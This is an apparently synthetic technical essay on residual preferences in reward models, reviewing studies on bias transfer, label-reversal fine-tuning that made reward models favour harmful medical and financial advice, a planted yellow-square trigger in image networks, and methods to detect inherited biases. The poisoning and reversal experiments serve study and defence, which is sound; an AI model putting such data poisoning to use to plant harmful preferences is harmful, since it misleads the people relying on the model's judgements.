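This study doesn't measure negative transfer as Wang and colleagues define it, because the researchers didn't fine-tune the models on the target or compare them with a baseline trained on a small target set. The datasets also differ in prompts, responses and judges, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from preference shift. But the results are a good reason not to choose between pretrained models by their accuracy on forum votes, even when the principal wants the same broad quality as the crowd.

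### Checking the responses the model selects

A reward model in use doesn't judge random pairs. Best-of-N sampling and RLHF both favour responses whose scores are too high by mistake.

Suppose a draft's score is $q + 0.5L$, where $q$ is its quality and $L$ its length, both measured in standard deviations and unrelated to each other. The model ranks about 15% of random pairs differently from a model that scores quality alone. If it picks the best of $N$ drafts, the expected length of the winner is

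$$\mathbb{E}[L] = \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{1.25}}\,m_N,$$

where $m_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution. With four drafts, $m_N$ is 1.03 and the winner is 0.46 standard deviations longer than average. With 100 drafts, $m_N$ is 2.51 and the winner is 1.12 standard deviations longer. A modest taste for length left over from the forum can therefore give the charity's readers consistently long answers.

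Le and colleagues ran a small check of this kind. On UltraFeedback, Llama models trained on the other two helpfulness datasets picked the preferred response in 70% to 72% of pairs, but found the best of four responses only 44% to 49% of the time. Models with higher accuracy on pairs also did better with four responses, but the link was weak in Ma and colleagues' experiments.

The charity can run a larger check based on the set-up in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), in which a language model writes 100 varied responses to each of 50 prompts and several reward models score them all. From each set of 100 responses, the charity would take the one the pretrained model scores highest and the one the baseline scores highest. Staff would then choose between the two without knowing which model picked which, and they could skip any prompt where the picks are the same.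 If staff really prefer one model's picks 60% of the time, about 200 prompts with different picks give an 80% chance of detecting it. At just under a minute per choice, that takes about three hours.

Staff should also record how long each pick is and whether it states uncertainty where the evidence is weak. If the pretrained model does better than the baseline on random pairs, but its picks are longer and lose to the baseline's, the charity should give more weight to the comparison of picks, because its readers will see those answers.

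## What remains of earlier preferences after fine-tuning

The matched runs show whether the forum votes helped the charity, but not which of the forum's preferences the final model still has. A residual prior is a preference from an earlier training stage that still affects the model's scores after fine-tuning. In a linear reward model, simple algebra shows that the preferences that survive are the ones the principal's comparisons never test. Deep networks follow this rule only loosely.

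### How the weights move in a linear model

Suppose fine-tuning changes only the scoring layer, so that the score is $v \cdot e(x,y)$ with fixed features $e$. For each of the charity's comparisons, let $\Delta_i$ be the features of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one. The Bradley–Terry loss is $-\log\sigma(v\cdot\Delta_i)$, and one step of gradient descent at learning rate $\eta$ gives

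$$v_{\text{new}} = v + \eta\,\big(1-\sigma(v\cdot\Delta_i)\big)\,\Delta_i.$$

The factor in front of $\Delta_i$ is a single number, so each step moves the weights along one comparison's feature difference. However long training lasts, the weights have the form

$$v = v_0 + \sum_i c_i\,\Delta_i,$$

where $v_0$ holds the weights after preference pretraining and the $c_i$ are numbers. If a feature has the same value for both responses in every comparison, its entry in every $\Delta_i$ is zero and its weight never changes. The same goes for any combination of features at right angles to all the $\Delta_i$. With 4,096 features and 2,000 comparisons, there are at least 2,096 independent combinations of this kind.

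Suppose a model has two features, length and confidence, and training on the forum votes leaves them with weights of 2 and 1. The model gives a draft an 88% chance of being preferred to an equally confident draft that is one unit shorter, and a 73% chance of being preferred to an equally long draft that is one unit less confident. In the charity's comparisons, the drafts always differ by one unit of length but never in confidence, because the program that writes them always words uncertainty the same way. Staff choose the shorter draft 73% of the time.

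Fine-tuning moves the weights to (−1, 1). The model then predicts the staff's choices as well as any model could, including on new pairs from the same program. If the charity later changes the program, and a confident draft is compared with a hedged one of the same length, the model still gives the confident draft a 73% chance of being preferred. A target-only baseline starting from (0, 0) would end at (−1, 0) and give it 50%.

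If the two traits always vary together, staff only ever compare a long, confident draft with a short, hedged one. Every feature difference lies along (1, 1), so the data determine only the sum of the two weights. If staff choose the short, hedged draft 73% of the time, the sum has to fall from 3 to −1, and both weights fall by 2, to (0, −1). The model fits the data perfectly but now gives no weight to length, which the charity cares about. It still scores a long, hedged draft above a short, confident one, by exactly as much as before fine-tuning.

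Adam rescales each weight's step separately, so its updates can leave the span of the feature differences. The weight on a feature that never varies still gets no update. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights at every step, would eventually remove that weight. But at a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay setting of 0.01, it removes only a ten-millionth of the weight per step. With a low-rank adapter, decay normally shrinks the adapter, which pulls the model back towards the crowd's preferences.

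### Traits that appear in only a few comparisons

Now suppose that confidence does vary in some of the charity's comparisons, independently of length, and that staff choose the less confident draft 73% of the time. The best-fitting weight on confidence is then −1. The table shows the weight calculated with the earlier formula for early stopping, if the developer stops training when the crowd's influence on length has fallen to 5%.

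| Comparisons in which confidence varies | Weight before fine-tuning | Weight after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None of 2,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 50 of 2,000 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| All 2,000 | 1.00 | −0.90 |

With 50 comparisons that test confidence, the charity has enough evidence to correct the model, since a 95% interval for the best weight runs from about −1.6 to −0.4. The model still favours confident drafts because training stopped too early for this trait. Training 40 times as long would lower the weight to −0.90, but a large network would probably memorise the other comparisons by then. Repeating only those 50 pairs is safer. With only five comparisons, the interval would extend about two units on either side, and no training schedule could make up for the lack of evidence. If no comparison tests confidence, extra training on the same data won't correct the weight.

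### Planted biases in image models

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, made this argument for a linear classifier and then tested it on image networks. They added a small yellow square to some of the dog photos in ImageNet, a large set of labelled images, and trained a network on the modified set. They then fine-tuned the network on other image datasets, none of which contained the square. To measure what remained, they added the square to images the network had classified correctly and counted how many it then got wrong.

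When fine-tuning could change only the last layer, the square caused extra errors on every target dataset. When it could change all layers, the effect was smaller, and other network designs were less affected than the one in the main experiments. Putting the square on more dog photos strengthened the bias in the original network but had no clear effect on how much remained after fine-tuning.

The researchers also tried to remove the bias by putting the square on target images at random, so that it no longer predicted anything. Some of the bias remained when they fine-tuned only the last layer, but fine-tuning all layers removed it.

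A more natural bias was harder to remove. Salman and colleagues trained a network to tell old faces from young ones on 10,000 photos of celebrities, in which 80% of the old faces were men and 80% of the young ones were women. They then fine-tuned it on 10,000 other faces. When these were all women, half of them old, the network continued to associate men with old age, as the linear argument predicts, because gender never varied. The association also survived fine-tuning on a set with 2,500 faces of each combination of age and gender, even when fine-tuning could change every layer.

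A linear model with enough training would have lost most of that association. The network may have kept more of it because it can learn to classify each training face confidently without giving up the shortcut, after which the loss hardly changes its weights. A reward model with billions of parameters could do the same with 2,000 comparisons.

Fine-tuning on a large dataset does not remove an earlier bias if none of the examples test it. Networks trained on ordinary ImageNet photos associate round yellow shapes with tennis balls. After one was fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and no tennis-ball category, adding a yellow shape to the test images still skewed its predictions. Adding the shape had no such effect on a network trained only on CIFAR-10.

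### Side effects in deep networks

Fine-tuning all layers changes the features as well as the weights on them. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) analyses the simplest case, a score $v \cdot Bx$ in which a matrix $B$ turns the raw input $x$ into features. If a direction $u$ is at right angles to every fine-tuning input, gradient descent leaves its features, $Bu$, unchanged. But fine-tuning also changes $v$, so the effect of $u$ on the score, $v \cdot Bu$, can change even though no label bears on it. In experiments on deep image networks, fine-tuning changed features more for images similar to the fine-tuning data than for other images.

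For any network, a small training step on comparison $i$ changes the score gap of another pair $j$ by about

$$\eta\,\big(1-\sigma(\text{gap}_i)\big)\; g_i \cdot g_j,$$

where $g$ is the gradient of a pair's score gap with respect to all the weights that training can change. In the linear model, $g_i$ is just $\Delta_i$. An untested preference stays exactly the same only if its gradient is at right angles to those of all the training comparisons, which is unlikely when the same weights score every response.

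Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, measured these side effects in reward models. They fine-tuned two 8-billion-parameter versions of Skywork-Reward-V2, which had already learned from 26 million preference pairs. They trained each on 1,000 pairs of medical or financial advice with the labels reversed, so the harmful answer counted as better. As a control, they used 1,000 pairs of sound medical answers, with the politer one labelled better. The table shows the results for the Llama version.

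| | Before | Medical, reversed | Financial, reversed | Politeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose harmful advice, eight domains | 0% | 87.6% | 97.6% | 9.5% |
| Chose harmful answers to open-ended questions | 0.5% | 16.9% | 36.9% | 0.1% |
| Mean score of sound advice minus harmful advice | 37.1 | −2.6 | −3.6 | 3.0 |

The reversed preference spread from one kind of advice to others, such as legal and career advice. On open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, the original preference mostly remained. Accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2 fell from 96.3% to 85.3% after the medical training and to 89.8% after the financial training.

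None of the comparisons in the politeness control tested harmfulness, so under the linear argument the score gap between sound and harmful advice should have stayed at 37.1. It fell to 3.0, although the model still chose the sound answer in about 90% of pairs. Fine-tuning had drawn all the scores closer together, by a factor of three to six on RewardBench 2. The control is imperfect because the politer answers were also vaguer and, like the harmful ones, more reassuring.

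The scoring layer was free to change in all these runs, but it rotated by less than half a degree. Nearly all the change was in the features, which are fixed in the linear model. Puri and Prakash acknowledge that the scoring layer's stability may depend on their low learning rate and single pass through the data.

For the charity, these results are fairly encouraging. Comparisons about length on one health topic would probably correct the model on other health topics too, while the model would be more likely to keep the forum's taste on very different questions. But the reversed labels were perfectly consistent and all 1,000 pairs tested the same trait, which the charity can't expect of its own comparisons.

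### Llama and Gemma trained on the same comparisons

Christian and colleagues studied how long an inherited preference lasts when nobody chooses training comparisons to correct it. They built reward models from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (2 billion), and trained both with the same settings: two passes through the data, 16 comparisons per step, a rank-32 adapter and a learning rate of 0.00001. The training data were a Skywork dataset of about 77,000 comparisons and samples of about 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 comparisons from Unified Feedback.

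After every 1,000 steps, they had the reward model score each token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They then compared the two models' rankings of achievement words, such as "success", and relationship words, such as "love".

On the Skywork data, the gap between the two models was widest at the start and narrowed over the first four snapshots. The Gemma model raised its scores for words such as "choice" and lowered them for "neighbors", while the Llama model raised its scores for "families" and lowered them for "accuracy". The rankings settled by about step 4,000 of 9,578, before the models had finished their first pass through the data. The rest of training did not close the gap.

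The estimate of roughly 100,000 comparisons comes from the Unified Feedback runs, in which the final gap was smaller with more data. The larger samples also meant more training steps (about 1,600 for the smallest sample and 13,000 for the largest), so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of new comparisons from that of longer training. Even the smallest sample had more than six times as many comparisons as the charity had.

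The Qwen model still differed from the other two after the largest sample, which suggests that 100,000 isn't a general threshold. It favoured relationship words even more strongly than the Gemma model, and on the Skywork data its gap with the Llama model did not narrow. Christian and colleagues also tested a pair of Llama and Gemma reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, and found a striking gap between them. Those researchers added a penalty to preserve the models' ability to generate text, and this penalty may also have preserved the inherited preferences. The text-prediction loss that Cheng and colleagues used in fine-tuning could have a similar side effect.

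All these preferences came from language-model pretraining, not from votes. The original Llama and Gemma language models, before any reward-model training, show the same difference in the probabilities they give to these words.

The adapters and small models limit how far the results apply. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) reports that models generally learn less and forget less with low-rank adapters than with full fine-tuning. Adapters also typically need a learning rate about ten times as high, according to *LoRA Primer*, a guide from the AI company Thinking Machines. A developer who updated all the weights, or used a higher learning rate, might close the gap with fewer comparisons. Larger models could be harder to correct, since the difference between the Llama and Gemma language models in their preference for "Freedom" or "Love" mostly grew with size, but the researchers did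 not train larger reward models to test this.

Adapters and a low learning rate can't be the whole explanation. Puri and Prakash used the same adapter rank, learning rate and batch size, and reversed a strong preference with 1,000 comparisons in 63 steps. Their models were larger, and their different scaling of the adapter's output made each update stronger. Still, the contrast suggests that the content of the comparisons matters more than their number. All 1,000 of theirs bore directly on the preference being reversed, whereas general preference data rarely includes a choice between achievement and relationships.

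### Evidence from language models

Two studies of language models point the same way. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, tracked how models balance honesty and kindness. In their test, someone has baked a cake that deserves, say, one star out of five, and the language model chooses what to tell the baker from eight options, such as "not amazing". From many such choices, the researchers estimated the weights in

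$$U = \omega_{\text{inf}}\,U_{\text{inf}} + \omega_{\text{soc}}\,U_{\text{soc}} + \omega_{\text{pre}}\,U_{\text{pre}},$$

where the three terms stand for conveying the truth, making the listener feel good, and showing the listener which of these the speaker cares about.

Murthy and colleagues trained models using all eight combinations of two starting models (Llama and Qwen), two preference datasets (UltraFeedback and Anthropic's) and two training algorithms. The largest shifts came in the first quarter of training. UltraFeedback led to more weight on the truth, and Anthropic's comparisons generally led to more weight on kindness. But under every combination of data and algorithm, the Qwen model gave more weight to the truth than the Llama model did, and the two did not converge. This pattern of early shifts and a lasting gap resembles what Christian and colleagues saw in reward models. But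 Murthy and colleagues trained for only one pass, and they gave every model an initial round of training on the preferred answers.

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, found a likely reason why ordinary preference data changes values so little. They followed the stances of Llama and Qwen language models on 550 questions about topics such as immigration and abortion. Training on example answers changed these stances quickly, but further training on UltraFeedback or Anthropic's comparisons barely moved them. The preferred and rejected responses usually took the same stance and differed mainly in style, so in terms of the linear model, stance was a feature that hardly varied.

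To test this explanation, the researchers generated two responses with opposite stances to each of 9,453 prompts. They trained models on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. When the preferred stance matched the model's earlier one, DPO greatly strengthened it. When the two conflicted, the model moved only partway towards the preferred stance and did not adopt it as its main one. PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm with a penalty for moving away from the starting model, left the stance on immigration almost unchanged in both cases. Even comparisons that test a value directly may therefore fail to reverse it if the training method keeps the model close to its starting point.

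### Two rounds of preference training

There is less evidence about preferences learned from comparisons, which are what preference pretraining would leave behind. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) used DPO with low-rank adapters to train Llama 3.1 8B on one kind of preference and then on another. They ran each pair of preferences in both orders, so the run in which a preference came first can serve as its target-only baseline.

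In the table, accuracy is the share of test pairs on which training shifted the model towards the preferred response, relative to the original Llama model. A model that had learned nothing would score 50%.

| Dataset | First stage → second stage | Second preference, trained alone | Second preference, trained second | First preference, before and after the second stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | harmless → helpful | 66.1 | 57.8 | 67.0 → 61.4 |
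| Anthropic | helpful → harmless | 67.0 | 59.7 | 66.1 → 55.4 |
| HelpSteer2 | verbosity → coherence | 66.0 | 59.8 | 86.1 → 80.1 |
| HelpSteer2 | coherence → verbosity | 86.1 | 83.9 | 66.0 → 57.0 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | harmless → helpful | 67.3 | 58.7 | 95.6 → 95.9 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | helpful → harmless | 95.6 | 95.4 | 67.3 → 57.4 |
| UltraFeedback | instruction following → honesty | 82.4 | 86.0 | 85.1 → 87.8 |
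| UltraFeedback | honesty → instruction following | 85.1 | 87.9 | 82.4 → 84.1 |

The earlier preference survived at least in part in every run, and in most runs it interfered with learning the later one (negative transfer). Training on harmlessness first lowered accuracy on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons from 66.1% to 57.8%. The first stage helped with the two UltraFeedback preferences, which reward similar answers.

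The HelpSteer2 runs are closest to the charity's situation, since each stage had only about 2,000 comparisons and one of the preferences concerned verbosity. Training on coherence afterwards only reduced accuracy on verbosity from 86.1% to 80.1%. The smaller differences in the table could be due to chance, because the researchers used a single random seed and at most about 1,000 test pairs for each preference.

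These runs probably overstate how much of the earlier preferences would remain in a reward model. In this version of DPO, the second stage measures each score gap relative to its value at the end of the first stage. Every measured gap therefore starts at zero, and the loss initially gives all pairs equal weight, including those the model gets badly wrong. Fine-tuning a reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss gives those pairs the most weight. On the other hand, the first stage in these runs was about as large as the second, whereas a principal with 2,000 comparisons may have to correct a model trained on millions of votes.

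Bhandari and colleagues also found that the second stage moved the adapter almost at right angles to its first-stage direction, instead of reversing it. This fits the idea that later training often leaves earlier preferences intact. But it is weak evidence for this, because the adapter has 84 million parameters, and in a space that large most pairs of directions are nearly at right angles.

Puri and Prakash's experiment is closer in form, since it used reward models with far more comparisons in the first stage than in the second. But it has no baseline without the 26 million pairs, so some of the preference for sound advice that survived on distant questions may come from language-model pretraining. The preference data probably contributed, because the original Llama language model assigned the harmful advice a higher likelihood than the sound advice in 24.8% of pairs, while the reward model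 never scored it higher, though likelihood and reward are different measures. Skywork's developers had also curated their pairs, so the result may not carry over to raw forum votes.

Other evidence is even more limited. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that fine-tuning reward models on pairs made to counteract their learned biases reduced the average mismatch with human judgements by only 6.9%. In robotics, *Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes a reward network that almost stopped learning when its training switched from demonstrations to preferences. That switch also changed the loss function, whereas preference pretraining with the Bradley–Terry loss would not.

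None of these experiments compares reward models trained with and without a stage of crowd votes, after fine-tuning both on the same principal's comparisons, on traits that those comparisons left out. The charity's matched runs could be used for this test. Both models start with the same preferences from language-model pretraining, so a consistent difference in how they score confident and hedged drafts would come from the forum votes if it held across random seeds.

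## Detecting a residual prior

The charity can compare how its two models score confident and hedged drafts because it already suspects that forum voters like confidence. The votes may also have left preferences that nobody has thought of, and a reward model's score doesn't show what produced it. Researchers have searched for inherited preferences by scoring thousands of one-word answers, giving reward models opinion surveys, and editing one trait of a response at a time. These tests show what a model prefers, but to find out whether a preference came from the votes, the developer also has to fine-tune from two starting points and compare the results.

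### Scoring every one-word answer

The broadest search is exhaustive token search, which Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. The developer writes a question that calls for a one-word value judgement, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The reward model scores every token in its vocabulary as the answer, about 128,000 tokens for a model built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for one built on Gemma 2. The developer sorts the tokens by score and reads both ends of the list.

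This can reveal preferences that nobody was looking for. Two reward models from the same developer were trained on the same preference data, but the Gemma version gave its top scores to words such as "love" and "wonder", while the Llama version scored "freedom" highest. Both gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, possibly because those words often appear in the unsafe responses that annotators reject.

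A developer can measure one value by checking where words from a prepared list rank among a reward model's token scores. Christian and colleagues (2026) did this for ten public reward models, four built on Gemma and six on Llama, using psychologists' lists of achievement and relationship words. They compared ranks because raw scores from different models have different scales, with the average token score ranging from about −30 to 17 across the ten models.

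The survey used 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. When the question asked for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked achievement words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and relationship words lower, as in the researchers' own training runs. Both differences reversed when it asked for the worst thing. Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation) was 0.40 to 0.43. If the ranks follow a bell curve, a random rank from the higher group beats one from the lower group about 61% of the time. The difference was clearer at the top of the lists. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included five relationship words and no achievement words for the Gemma-based models, compared with 3.7 relationship words and 2.3 achievement words for the Llama-based ones.

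The questions about the worst thing are an important control because a model may give some words high scores whatever the question. The 2025 study found that most of the ten models scored common words higher both as the greatest thing and as the worst. If scores reflect a real value, they should reverse when the question does. In the 2026 survey, this happened for words about caring for others but not for words about authority. The Llama-based models ranked authority words higher than the Gemma-based models did for both kinds of question, which may reflect a bias toward the words more than a preference for authority.

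The charity could write its own lists, one with words such as "certainty" and one with words such as "caution", and ask for the best and worst quality in medical advice. It can't test for a preference for length this way, because every answer is one word long. A model might also rank the word "honesty" highly and still prefer drafts that hide uncertainty. The search is therefore most useful for finding possible preferences to test on full answers.

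### Comparing the language models underneath

A difference between two reward models may have existed in their language models before any preference training. To check, Christian and colleagues compared the probabilities that the language models themselves give to each one-word answer. Their reasoning starts from RLHF, which ideally turns a language model with probabilities $p$ into one with probabilities

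$$q(y) \propto p(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)},$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets how strongly training follows it. Solving for the reward gives $\ln q(y) - \ln p(y)$, up to a scale and a constant. Any two language models therefore define an implicit reward, the one that would turn the first model into the second.

In practice, the largest log ratios belong to junk tokens that neither model would ever write. The researchers' mixture-weighted log-ratio score corrects for this by multiplying the log ratio by the token's average probability:

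$$\text{MWLR} = \tfrac12\,(p+q)\,(\ln q - \ln p).$$

The table gives constructed probabilities for two language models that name the most important quality in medical advice.

| Answer | First model, $p$ | Second model, $q$ | $\ln q - \ln p$ | MWLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| certainty | 0.05 | 0.40 | 2.08 | 0.47 |
| honesty | 0.50 | 0.10 | −1.61 | −0.48 |
| a fragment of code | $10^{-12}$ | $10^{-8}$ | 9.21 | 0.00000005 |

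The fragment of code is the biggest difference between the models when measured by the plain log ratio. The weighted score reduces that difference to almost nothing and puts "certainty" and "honesty" at opposite ends.

Christian and colleagues tested the score on a model with a known bias. They trained a copy of Gemma to answer such questions with one of ten authority words, including "obedience" and "hierarchy", then compared it with the original on nine questions left out of training. The weighted score ranked all ten words highest, while several alternatives, including the plain log ratio, missed some of them. But the model went through the 360 training examples 50 times, which made the planted preference very strong, so the test doesn't show that the score would detect a faint one.

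In comparisons between the original Gemma and Llama models, "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 combinations of model sizes, which matches the difference between the reward models built on them.

The method only works on models that predict text, so the charity can't apply it directly to an ordinary reward model. The charity can instead use it to compare two candidate language models before choosing one, or to compare a chat model before and after training on the reward.

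### Giving a reward model an opinion survey

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven public reward models on multiple-choice questions. The reward model scores each option $c$ as an answer to question $q$, and a softmax function turns the scores into shares:

$$P(c \mid q) = \frac{e^{r(q,c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{r(q,c')}}.$$

Elle then compared these shares with how groups of people had answered. For questions whose $N$ options have a natural order, alignment is

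$$A = 1 - \frac{W_1}{N-1},$$

averaged over the questions, where $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of shares, counting one step between neighbouring options. An alignment of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 is the greatest possible mismatch. For options without an order, Elle used the Jensen–Shannon distance instead.

Suppose the charity asks how often an answer should admit that the evidence is weak, and the reward model scores the four options 1, 1, 0 and 0.

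| | Always | Usually | Sometimes | Never | Alignment with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 37% | 37% | 13% | 13% | |
| Charity staff | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0.72 |
| Forum voters | 30% | 40% | 20% | 10% | 0.96 |

The model's scores seem to match the forum's view. If they were three times as large (3, 3, 0 and 0), the model would still rank the options in the same order, but its alignment would be 0.87 with the staff and 0.83 with the forum. The scale of the scores alone can therefore change which group a model appears to match. Fine-tuning can change that scale a great deal, as it did in Puri and Prakash's experiments. Before running a survey, the charity should multiply all the scores by the factor that makes them best predict its staff's choices on held-out comparisons.

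On PRISM, alignment with all respondents together ranged from 0.732 to 0.930 across models. Elle did not rescale the scores, which may explain part of this difference. The ranking of groups by alignment varied less between models. On OpinionQA, a set of 493 questions from American opinion surveys, the average rank correlation between models was 0.67, and the models aligned best with Southerners and people with less formal education.

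That agreement doesn't prove that the models share those groups' opinions. A model that scores every option about the same gives each a nearly equal share, which matches any group whose members are divided. Groups with more extreme political views were among the worst matched, as we would expect if this explanation were right.

Elle also tried telling the models which group to answer for. The effects were small, and most models matched the target group better without the instruction. For the charity, a survey is a low-effort way to look for attitudes that are hard to build into pairs of drafts, such as a general trust in alternative medicine. It can't replace a test on drafts, because a model could score "always admit doubt" highly as a survey answer and still prefer drafts that give confident advice.

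### Editing one trait at a time

An edited pair is two versions of the same response that differ, as far as possible, in only one trait, such as length. If the model scores the longer version higher, the reason should be its length, not its accuracy or relevance.

The developer first has to decide which traits to test. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a way to find candidates automatically. The researchers took 50 response pairs that a reward model had scored, generated possible explanations for the scores, and filtered them using edited responses. Six potential biases remained, including redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and uncertainty expressed in numbers. The last would be relevant to the charity, because a draft can quote a percentage without being candid about the evidence.

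A language model that rewrites a response to change one trait also changes its wording in other ways. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* reduces this problem by comparing two rewrites instead of comparing a rewrite with the original. GPT-4o rewrites each response to add a trait, then rewrites the result to remove it. Some side effects remain. In the paper's example of a lengthened answer about exercise, the longer version also uses more technical words and says that people "may" benefit.

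The researchers made 100 pairs of responses for each of five traits and asked three people to judge each pair. On average, four public reward models preferred the longer response in 60.1% of pairs, while most judges preferred it in 33.7%. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. The models also preferred responses formatted as lists in 89.5% of pairs, but people preferred lists about as often. A model's strong preference can therefore be called an error only after it has been compared with the preferences of the people the model is meant to represent.

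The study's second measure, miscalibration, is the share of pairs on which the model and the majority of judges disagree. It averaged 39.4%, but the judges often disagreed with one another too. On the paper's scale, a unanimous vote counts as 100% agreement and a two-to-one vote as 67%, so three judges choosing at random would average 75%. The judges averaged 71.9% on length and 74.1% on flattery. Their majorities on single pairs were therefore close to arbitrary for these two traits, and no model could have matched them well. The difference in skew is stronger evidence because much of that noise averages out over 100 pairs.

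The charity's staff should agree more often because they have a written policy to follow, but they need the same precautions as in the audit and shouldn't know which trait is being tested.

The test for confidence needs a more careful design, because the charity wants doubt only where the evidence is weak. Fein and colleagues say a good reward model should rank four versions of an answer in this order, from best to worst: correct and direct, correct but hedged, wrong but hedged, and wrong and direct. A model that always penalises hedging would rank the wrong, direct answer above the wrong, hedged one. The charity should also edit drafts on both kinds of question, those with strong evidence and those with weak evidence. If it tested only questions with weak evidence, it couldn't tell a model that follows its policy from one that rewards every hedge.

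### How many rankings an edit can reverse

Skew measures how often a model prefers the edited version, but not by how much. When two versions are otherwise identical, even a tiny bias can decide every pair. Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) therefore used two measures in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*. Both involve adding a short statement, such as "I am a woman.", to the start of a response.

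Auto-influence compares the same response with two different prefixes, $p_1$ and $p_2$. If the model prefers the first version in a share $w$ of cases, the auto-influence is the size of $w - 0.5$. Cross-influence puts the prefixes on two different responses, the one that people preferred and the one they rejected, and measures the change in accuracy:

$$\alpha = \text{acc}(p_1 + \text{preferred},\ p_2 + \text{rejected}) - \text{acc}(\text{no prefixes}).$$

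The researchers trained Llama 2 on votes from the Reddit community legaladvice, so this is direct evidence about forum preferences. The model preferred a response that began "I am a woman." to the same response without it in 98.8% of cases. Adding the statement to the rejected response lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points from 79%, and adding it to the preferred response raised accuracy by 9 points. The model also preferred responses that began "I am a man." to those without the prefix in 93% of cases, so part of the effect may come from having any personal opening.

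The charity can adapt the second measure to confidence. It would take comparisons its model already ranks correctly, rewrite the worse draft in each to sound more confident, and count how many rankings change. Even if the model scores the confident version of almost any draft higher, the bias will rarely affect which answer the charity sends to a reader if only 2% of the rankings change, but it will affect many of those choices if 18% do.

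### The two-start test

Edited pairs can show that the final model gives confident responses higher scores, but this tendency could have come from the votes, the charity's own comparisons or the original language model. The two-start test distinguishes these sources by tracking how the two models from the matched runs differ during fine-tuning. It adapts Christian and colleagues' comparison of reward models built on Llama and Gemma, but its starting models differ only in the votes, not in language-model pretraining.

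The extra work is to save checkpoints and score edited pairs at each one. For a trait with $K$ edited pairs, let $y_i'$ be the version with more of the trait and $y_i$ the version with less. The model's preference for the trait at step $t$ is

$$b(t) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{r_t(x_i,y_i') - r_t(x_i,y_i)}{s_t}.$$

The factor $s_t$ puts the two models on a common scale. As with the survey, the developer chooses it so that the rescaled scores best predict the staff's choices on held-out comparisons. The quantity to follow is

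$$D(t) = b_{\text{votes}}(t) - b_{\text{no votes}}(t).$$

One pass through the comparisons takes only 31 steps, so the charity should save a checkpoint about every ten steps. The earliest checkpoints are hard to interpret because the model trained without votes starts with a random scoring layer, and its scores aren't meaningful until it predicts the staff's choices better than chance.

If $D$ falls to zero, fine-tuning has removed the votes' influence on that trait. If it is still falling at the last checkpoint, training stopped too soon. If it levels off above zero, the charity's comparisons probably don't test the trait. But lowering the learning rate towards the end of training also flattens the curve, so the developer should check by training a little longer at a constant rate.

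If the developer can't get the same language model without preference pretraining, a second model pretrained on another crowd's preferences can serve as the other starting point. This version of the test is less sensitive, because any taste that both crowds share cancels out.

### Telling a residual prior from seed noise

Two training runs on the same data can also produce different preferences by chance. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured this by pretraining a language model five times with different random seeds and fine-tuning each copy five times on the same human preferences. The 25 reward models had almost the same accuracy on comparisons like those in their training data. They disagreed more on other responses, especially when they came from different pretraining runs. Two models from different pretraining runs chose different winners from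 the same 16 responses more than half the time.

The seeds in that experiment affected language-model pretraining, but an accident of preference pretraining could survive fine-tuning in the same way. Repeating only the fine-tuning would not reveal it. Suppose a model's preference for confidence varies with a standard deviation of $\sigma_P$ between preference pretraining runs and $\sigma_F$ between fine-tuning runs. With $P$ pretraining runs, each fine-tuned $F$ times, the standard error of the average is

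$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_P^2}{P} + \frac{\sigma_F^2}{PF}}.$$

If $\sigma_P$ is 0.2 and $\sigma_F$ is 0.1, fine-tuning one pretrained model 50 times gives a standard error of 0.20. Pretraining three models and fine-tuning each twice gives 0.12.

Preference pretraining is expensive, so the developer might repeat it on only a sample of the votes. A charity that uses someone else's pretrained model can't repeat it, but it can show that that particular model still rewards confidence, which is enough to justify correcting it.

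### Other explanations for the same preference

The principal's own comparisons can give the model a preference that the principal doesn't hold. Suppose the charity's drafting program uses more technical terms in its better-informed drafts. Staff choose these drafts for their accuracy, and the model learns to score technical terms highly. It does so about equally from either start, so $D$ is near zero. The developer can confirm the cause by counting how often the more technical draft won in the training comparisons.

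*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* found this pattern in public preference data. When only one of the two responses in a training pair contained jargon, the one with jargon won 54.4% of the time. But when jargon was the main difference between two edited versions, people mostly chose the plainer one.

The experiments by Kumar and colleagues show how to trace a preference to the data. The researchers prompted several language models to compare responses with different prefixes, and each model had its own pattern of preferences. After training on Reddit votes, all the models favoured the same prefixes. After training on Anthropic's comparisons instead, they preferred responses with no prefix. The models started with different preferences, and the ones they shared after training depended on the dataset, which points to the data as the cause. However, the researchers measured the original models' preferences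 by prompting and the trained models' by their scores, so the evidence for convergence is weaker.

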